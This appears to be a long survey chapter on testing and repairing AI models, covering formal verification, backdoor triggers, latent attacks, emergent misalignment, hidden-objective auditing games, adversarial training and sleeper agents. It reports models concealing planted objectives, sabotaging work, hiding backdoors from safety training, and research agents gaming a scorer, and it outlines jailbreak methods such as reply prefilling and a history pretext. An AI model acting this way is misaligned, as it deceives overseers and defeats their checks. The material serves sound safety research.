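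The world model may also be wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because the world can change. In their example, people may start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier road tests misleading. The same change would also invalidate a proof based on the old behaviour.

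Their answer is that a world model should allow for more possibilities than will really occur. This protects against some mistakes, but it has the same drawback as a loose interval bound. If the model allows for every way that other drivers might behave, the verifier may be unable to approve any journey.

In one set of questions in the verification competition, the task was to prove that a controller would stabilise a small drone. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. However, the world model was itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion in two dimensions, so a proof applies to a real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

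The most prominent attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began funding work in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

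The programme changed direction before reaching that stage. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the team was moved to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

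By then the programme had committed all its money for tools but not all its money for applications. It is due to end in late 2027, and its first priority is cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

This goal is more modest than guaranteeing the safety of a powerful AI system, but the critics' objections are weaker here. Engineers can specify exactly which messages a firewall should let through, and they know far more about how a program runs than about how people behave. AI systems could write both the program and the proof, and a small, trusted checker could reject any mistakes. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking the specification and the assumptions, since even a perfect proof doesn't help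 if the firewall's rules let the wrong messages through.

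## Searching inside the network

Proofs of good behaviour are out of reach for large language models, and testers may be unable to construct the input that makes a model fail. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor, a failure with a secret trigger, in the lamp shop's model, so that it pays a refund to any customer who types a particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $6\times10^{18}$ such sequences, and trying a million per second would take about 200,000 years. A gradient search may not help either, because an almost correct sequence may not bring the model any closer to paying.

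Some triggers are even harder to find by testing. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, gives the example of a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No tester could type this trigger, but Casper expects the model would still contain a substantial amount of circuitry for the misbehaviour. Alignment researchers especially want to find such circuitry because they are concerned about hidden aims.

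### Directions and features

A language model calculates a long list of activations for every token at every layer. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of changes to the numbers, and some directions correspond to something a person can recognise. A common way to find one is to subtract two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

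For the lamp shop, $\bar{a}_{+}$ might be the average activations in conversations where the model refuses a refund, and $\bar{a}_{-}$ the average in those where it grants one. Researchers might then make the model refuse more often by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations as it runs, a technique called steering. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could switch a chat model's refusals on or off.

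This method requires the testers to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each list of activations $a$ from a few dictionary entries:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it after what it seems to represent, such as "sarcasm". The name is their interpretation and can be wrong.

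### Latent attacks

In a latent attack, the searcher changes a network's activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, look for the worst permitted change $\delta$ at a chosen layer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

$h(x)$ denotes the activations at that layer, and $g$ the rest of the network. The search uses projected gradient descent on activations instead of pixels. It runs the network normally up to the chosen layer, then repeatedly adjusts the activations there within the limit $\epsilon$.

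Suppose the lamp shop's model has an internal number $t$, which is 1 if the secret sequence appears and 0 otherwise, and the model pays a refund whenever $5t-2$ is positive. In ordinary conversations $t$ is 0 and the result is −2, so testers who can only type see no sign of the backdoor. A latent attack that raises $t$ to 0.5 makes the result 0.5, so the model pays. The testers then know that something inside the model can cause an undeserved refund, but they don't know the trigger. In a real network the signal would probably be spread over many activations, but the search would work the same way.

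The choice of layer affects how hard the attack is. Suppose a model checks whether two numbers multiply to give RSA-2048. An attack after the check only has to change the result from "no" to "yes", but an attack before it may have to supply the correct factors, which is as hard as factoring RSA-2048. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and found that fairly early ones worked best in transformers.

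Researchers used latent attacks, which alter a network's activations, mainly to train networks to resist them. They did not assume that a real attacker could alter activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses a targeted version, which searches for a particular kind of harmful answer. This suits a developer who has a rough idea of what a backdoor does but doesn't know what triggers it.

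Latent attacks can also serve as a stress test. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compared them to the safety factors engineers use for buildings. A building might have to withstand five times the greatest expected load. Similarly, a model that behaves well even when someone tampers with its activations should have some margin against unexpected inputs.

### States that no input can cause

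A latent attack can also find failures that no input could cause. The small network in the section on proofs can never give an output above 1, because only one of its two hidden units can be active at a time. A latent attack can set both units to 1 and get an output of 2, which breaks the specification. Casper and colleagues keep each activation within the range it takes on ordinary inputs, but that wouldn't help here, because each unit can reach 1 on its own.

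*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a language model normally puts it in a state that no prompt can produce. If prompt length is limited, the number of possible prompts is finite, so prompts can produce only a finite number of states. These are isolated points in a continuous space, and the probability that a steered state lands exactly on one of them is zero. The proof covers both random steering directions and those calculated from two averages. Even if someone chooses a direction that forces a match at one token, the states differ again at the next.

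The researchers also looked for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three models with public weights. They tried converting the activations back into the nearest text and, separately, putting many examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. Neither method reproduced the activations.

The theorem covers only exact matches, so a prompt might still cause the same harmful answer through slightly different activations. A failure under steering is therefore a reason to search for such a prompt, but not evidence that one exists. This distinction is important for a company whose customers can only type prompts. It matters less for a model with public weights, because an attacker can alter the activations directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) notes that Meta's red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights are public,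 reportedly included no such attacks.

Steering can also produce unnatural behaviour because it moves activations in a straight line, while a model's normal activations may lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) demonstrates this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" When the researchers moved activations along a curve fitted to the model's normal ones, its answers changed smoothly and in order. Moving them in a straight line produced patterns of answers far from the model's usual ones.

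### The features behind emergent misalignment

In feature inspection, researchers look at which features are active and then change them to see whether they affect behaviour. The best-known example began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

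In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported similar results at OpenAI with models trained on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

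1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the bad training, and recorded the features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature to the original model to see whether its answers became malicious, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten most effective features.

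The researchers named the strongest of the ten "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features represented sarcasm. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

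Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Making a malicious character more active helps the model predict insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, and the model takes on the rest of the character's behaviour too.

Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any bad training and compared their effects with those of random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering individual features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found stories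 about villains and domination.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others Wang and colleagues examined, although they had used some of the same models to choose the feature.

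The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps of four secure code examples each, the model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, compared with the 6,000 insecure examples that had caused the misalignment. Training on good health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

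The researchers also acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and had questions that reliably produced it. The training was brief and narrow, so the bad character was likely to be one of the largest changes inside the model. As a partial check, they repeated the ranking using only the training examples, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. Someone who did not know about the problem could have noticed them, but would have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

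### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the system that rewards it without doing what its developers want. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it.

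One technique from the game was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another was to give it plain text to continue, with no conversation. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may still reveal it when it isn't writing as one.

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and nobody can play twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that can play the game many times. It can chat with the target, inspect the target's features and search its training data. In one run, the agent found a feature suggesting that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the target.

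A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early theory, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Inspecting features and searching the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

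### Whether internal access helps an auditor

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, which cover 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing.

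Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. In three of the setups below, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
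| Continuing a reply that someone else has started, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not require access to the model's activations. Internal tools helped most with models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that were trained on conversations and had the same weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

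Some of these failures came from the auditor rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked only general questions about coding. Steering for honesty failed in a different way, because it often made models admit to misconduct they had not learned, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

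Internal tools also had clear successes. The auditor found one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. It succeeded in 14 runs with another internal tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. That was almost as many as the 15 it achieved with two of the helper-assisted tools.

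An internal tool may appear useful only because the auditor asked poor questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 720 small models. Each used ten facts, including the level of oversight and whether logging was on, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to break a safety policy. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

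When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that use gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts affect the decision, whereas most of the other tools mostly show which facts are present. For example, a feature for "logging is off" can be active even when the model doesn't use that fact.

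How much internal tools help also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. All three internal tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test that used only the models' behaviour. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among about 2,100 transcripts. None of the three had learned to hide its sabotage, so the test provides little evidence about models that have. *AuditBench* cites an earlier game in which conversation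 alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The case for looking inside the network is therefore stronger when a model conceals its behaviour.

### Planted failures and natural ones

Nearly all these successes involve failures that researchers planted. Brief training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so a planted failure may be easier to find than one that developed gradually along with everything else the model learned. But many models with planted failures were also trained to conceal them, while an ordinary flaw may not be hidden at all.

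In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for examining a network's internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. An investigating model looked for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading names in the code. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

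Some predictors could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in words. None did better than a predictor that only read the transcript, although all three tools had helped in earlier games with planted failures. On natural behaviours, the tools sometimes gave a useful clue, but at other times they missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. They almost never identified the cause explicitly, so the predictor had to guess it from a list of active concepts.

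Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours were simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces. The test was also about what would have changed the behaviour, whereas companies often use internal tools to judge what a model knew, which a transcript may not show. For instance, they use them to judge whether a model recognised that it was concealing a mistake.

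Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim about what a model knows often implies a claim about what caused its behaviour. If a tool suggests that a model believed it had permission to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction without that belief. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, and treating untested claims as only suggestive.

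## Retraining on the failures found

The lamp shop tried adversarial training when it fine-tuned its model on corrected versions of 14 conversations that had ended in undeserved refunds. If all 14 customers had invented a tracking number, the model could learn either to check the warehouse log or to refuse anyone who mentions a tracking number. Either behaviour would give a perfect score on the 14 conversations. The results would differ only when a liar told a new story or an honest customer quoted a real tracking number.

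The same doubt hangs over every repair of this kind. The network may have learned the rule, or only what the attacks look like.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

$S(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of the input $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the two sides take turns:

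1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the alteration of each example that does the most damage.
3. Hold those alterations fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on them.
4. Repeat with a new batch, searching again each time, because the worst alteration changes when the weights do.

If the search in the second step misses a kind of failure, that failure adds nothing to the loss, so training does not target it. For small changes to images, projected gradient descent searches the permitted set $S(x)$ quite thoroughly, which is probably why adversarial training survived the re-tests that broke other image defences. For a chatbot, however, $S(x)$ might contain everything a person could type.

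The search adds a lot of computation to training. An ordinary training step calculates one gradient, and seven steps of projected gradient descent add seven more, so training takes about eight times as much computation. Searching for adversarial text can take far more. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* compares several ways of training Llama 2 7B to resist jailbreaks. One of them, R2D2, runs a gradient-guided search for adversarial strings during training, and it required 6,558 times as many passes through the network as training the model only on refusals.

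Retraining usually worsens ordinary performance too. Image classifiers lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and chat models tend to refuse more harmless requests. Llama 2 7B complied with 97.6% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones before the extra training, and with 93.6% to 96.2% afterwards, depending on the method.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to use adversarial training to bring a classifier's failure rate close to zero. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the classifier had to block any proposal that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier failed when it let such a proposal through.

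The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. It was first trained on snippets based on fan fiction, then went through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand and submitted any they thought described an injury but the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it.

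| Source of training data | Snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1, written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Round 2, paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Round 3, written with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Labellers found an injury in fewer than half of the first-round snippets, so many of the supposed failures were not failures.

The finished classifier blocked any snippet it gave more than about a 0.18% chance of describing an injury. It therefore rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but the story-writing model could generate replacements. Human raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, so the stories were hardly any worse. Such a strict filter would not suit every task, since a chatbot that rejected a quarter of harmless questions would be useless.

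Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set both before and after retraining. With only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a halving of that rate.

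There were some signs that the retraining generalised. Each later classifier was better at catching snippets written to fool the earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier also worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that training had not fixed. They also seemed milder: the worst of ten snippets that got past the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten that got past the final one only implied that somebody's father had died earlier.

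Redwood Research soon said, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that the tone of its original announcement of these results had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a completion that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by some odd text about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious and let it through.

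Redwood Research offered several reasons for the shortfall:

- The training examples were too mild. The contractors' instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they naturally wrote borderline cases.
- The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the third round. Contractors who found a trick that worked could keep using it.
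- The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks. When the researchers asked whether it thought an injury more likely than not, it said no for over 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted snippets, most of which did contain one.
- The task made it easy to fail by accident, through not understanding the text, whereas the team was most worried about harm that takes competence.

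The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement was illusory. The classifier may have learned to recognise text produced with the tool, and become more likely to flag only that text. More frequent retraining might have helped, because attacks with an obvious signature would have stopped working and contractors would have had to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories.

Redwood thought its own choices could explain the result, so it did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The project does show that a doubling of attack time can mean little, because the contractors were getting slower at finding one style of failure while much worse ones could still be found within an hour.

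### Go programs and the ring of stones

The injury project is hard to interpret because its labels are ambiguous and its classifier is weak. The board game Go has neither problem, because the rules decide who won and the best programs are far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that beat such programs by exploiting blind spots rather than playing well. The best-known attack gets the program to build a group of stones in a ring, which the program wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it. This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, but it loses to human amateurs.

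Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions that showed the ring attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the attacker. For the third, they replaced the program's convolutional network, which examines the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

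They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could query the program but not see its weights. The search column gives the number of positions the defended program examined before each move. About 64 positions are enough for the strongest versions of KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New attacker's strategy | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
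|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Lures the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
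| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the attacks used to build them. The version trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round experiment each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. They also made some new attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Still, that attacker had taken less than 5% as much computing to train as the program it was beating.

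Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They look much alike to a person, and a player who understands the trick can teach a beginner to avoid it. The ring appeared in a great many of KataGo's training games, but KataGo still didn't learn the general idea. It seems to have learned particular rings, as the lamp shop's model might learn particular lies.

The vision transformer, which learned only from games against itself, lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, even though the attacker had never trained against it. This rules out the convolutional architecture as the explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never see the positions that would correct its mistake.

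They think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program, since learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing in the nine-round experiment as learning to resist them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning.

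### Sleeper agents

An attacker can expose a flaw in a Go program by playing against it, but a search for a backdoor may never come across the trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. One of these "sleeper agents" misbehaved when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that summarises the experiment, the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their real trigger, and so better at hiding the behaviour.

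For example, suppose the lamp shop's model has a backdoor that pays a refund when a message contains the word "heliotrope", but sometimes also pays for "helicopter" or "periscope". The testers find these two failures and train the model to refuse refunds for both words. This training can remove the backdoor, or it can narrow the trigger to the exact word "heliotrope". If it narrows the trigger, the model will pass every test the shop knows how to run but still pay the refund for "heliotrope".

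Hubinger and colleagues inserted the triggers on purpose, so the result does not show that models develop such triggers by themselves. It does show that the number of failures found can fall without any improvement in the failure that matters. There is a similar doubt about training against scheming, because a model might learn to recognise the test instead of giving up the behaviour.

### Training against latent attacks

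Latent adversarial training tries to get around the missing trigger. It replaces the search over inputs with a latent attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

As before, $h_\theta$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest. The developer trains the model to behave well even while the attack pushes its activations towards misbehaviour. In the targeted version, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that makes a particular kind of bad answer most likely, rather than the one that maximises the loss on the good answer $y$.

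If the limit $\epsilon$ is too small, training can leave the backdoor in place. The lamp shop's backdoored model paid whenever $5t-2$ was positive, and the trigger set $t$ to 1. Suppose the latent attack may raise $t$ only to 0.5. Training could then change the rule to $5t-4$, which gives −1.5 under the attack, so the model refuses. But the real trigger still gives +1, so the model pays. The developer would need to allow changes of up to 1 to remove the backdoor, and would have no direct way of knowing this. If the limit is too large, the model may be trained to resist states that never occur.

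*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports an attempt to remove five backdoors that other researchers had planted. Each made a model give harmful answers after a secret keyword. The researchers knew roughly what the harmful answers were like but did not use the keywords. They first tried an ordinary method, which trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, and then added latent attacks. A separate network scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the keywords:

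| Keyword | Before, with keyword | Ordinary training, with keyword | Latent training, with keyword | Latent training, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary training had almost no effect on the second backdoor. Latent training did much better on all the backdoors, but it seems too strong to call it a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, as the researchers do. The keyword still lowered the score in every case shown here, and by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a developer worried about an unknown backdoor may not know what kind of bad answer to train against.

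The same paper tests latent training against jailbreaks. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B ordinary refusal training, with and without attacks on its activations and on the embeddings of its input:

| Attack | Before | Refusal training | With latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model writes and refines the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
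| Gradient-guided search for a string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training eliminated failures on plain requests but made the model somewhat easier for another model to jailbreak, as we would expect if it had mostly learned what a harmful request looks like. The latent version never trained on the text of a jailbreak, so it could not have learned to recognise one by its wording. Its results are therefore some of the better evidence that retraining can protect a model against attacks it has not seen. The latent version used nine times as much computing as refusal training alone, though far less than R2D2, and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%.

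The figures are rough because the automated judge was unreliable. The researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it reported as successful had failed. They also found a jailbreak by hand, in which the user claims to be studying twentieth-century history and asks how people made Molotov cocktails.

### Automated alignment researchers

Choosing the data, the layers and the limits takes many experiments, and AI systems can now run them. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* described a system at Anthropic in which five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel on one kind of failure. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, and trains a small target model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scores the result. The agents share their findings and repeat the process for up to 48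 hours.

The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and invented facts. For each one, the agents tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that they closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, an ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean is

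$$\sqrt[3]{0.6\times0.6\times0}=0$$

An agent therefore couldn't succeed by learning the quirks of one benchmark. The scorer also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The researchers hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the conversations run by the auditing tool Petri. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Whether the model learned something general seems to have depended on how varied the failures in training were.

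"Mitigate" is the right word for the results. In some comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed less than 30% of the gap.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. That result is also exaggerated, because the scores are noisy and the highest was chosen. The researchers accept that this is not a direct comparison, and it mainly shows that agents can try far more ideas than people can.

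A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases they built training data that copied a benchmark's format, which would have taught the target model what the test looked like. The monitor detected no cheating in the methods reported as best.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's Petri score to 65% in about 60 hours with only 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version. But Petri was the target of the training rather than an independent check, so this result is weaker evidence about unseen failures than the result with hidden benchmarks.

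*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident. The Anthropic researchers chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, since they could check with a fixed test whether a method works. This check isn't available for failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark, which the researchers list among the main obstacles.

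### ReSI

The agents at Anthropic improved scores on fixed tests. A system called ReSI instead attacks the model again after each repair. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, published in October, describe a round of its work as follows:

1. Three automated attack methods look for jailbreaks that work on the current model.
2. An AI agent tries short training runs with different combinations of attacks and training methods, and picks up to two.
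3. It trains these in full and adjusts them if they fall short.
4. The version with the largest safety gain becomes the new model, provided that it still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original did.

One adjustment directly addresses the tracking number problem. If a version refuses too many harmless requests, the system writes harmless requests in the same style as the attacks and adds them to the training data. The style then no longer predicts the right answer, so the model has to rely on the content.

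The table shows attack success rates for four models before and after ReSI training. WildJailbreak contains the same kind of requests as the training data. ReSI training did not include the other two attacks, H-CoT and X-Teaming. H-CoT interferes with a model's written reasoning about safety, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents that adapt their approach over a conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
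|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% |

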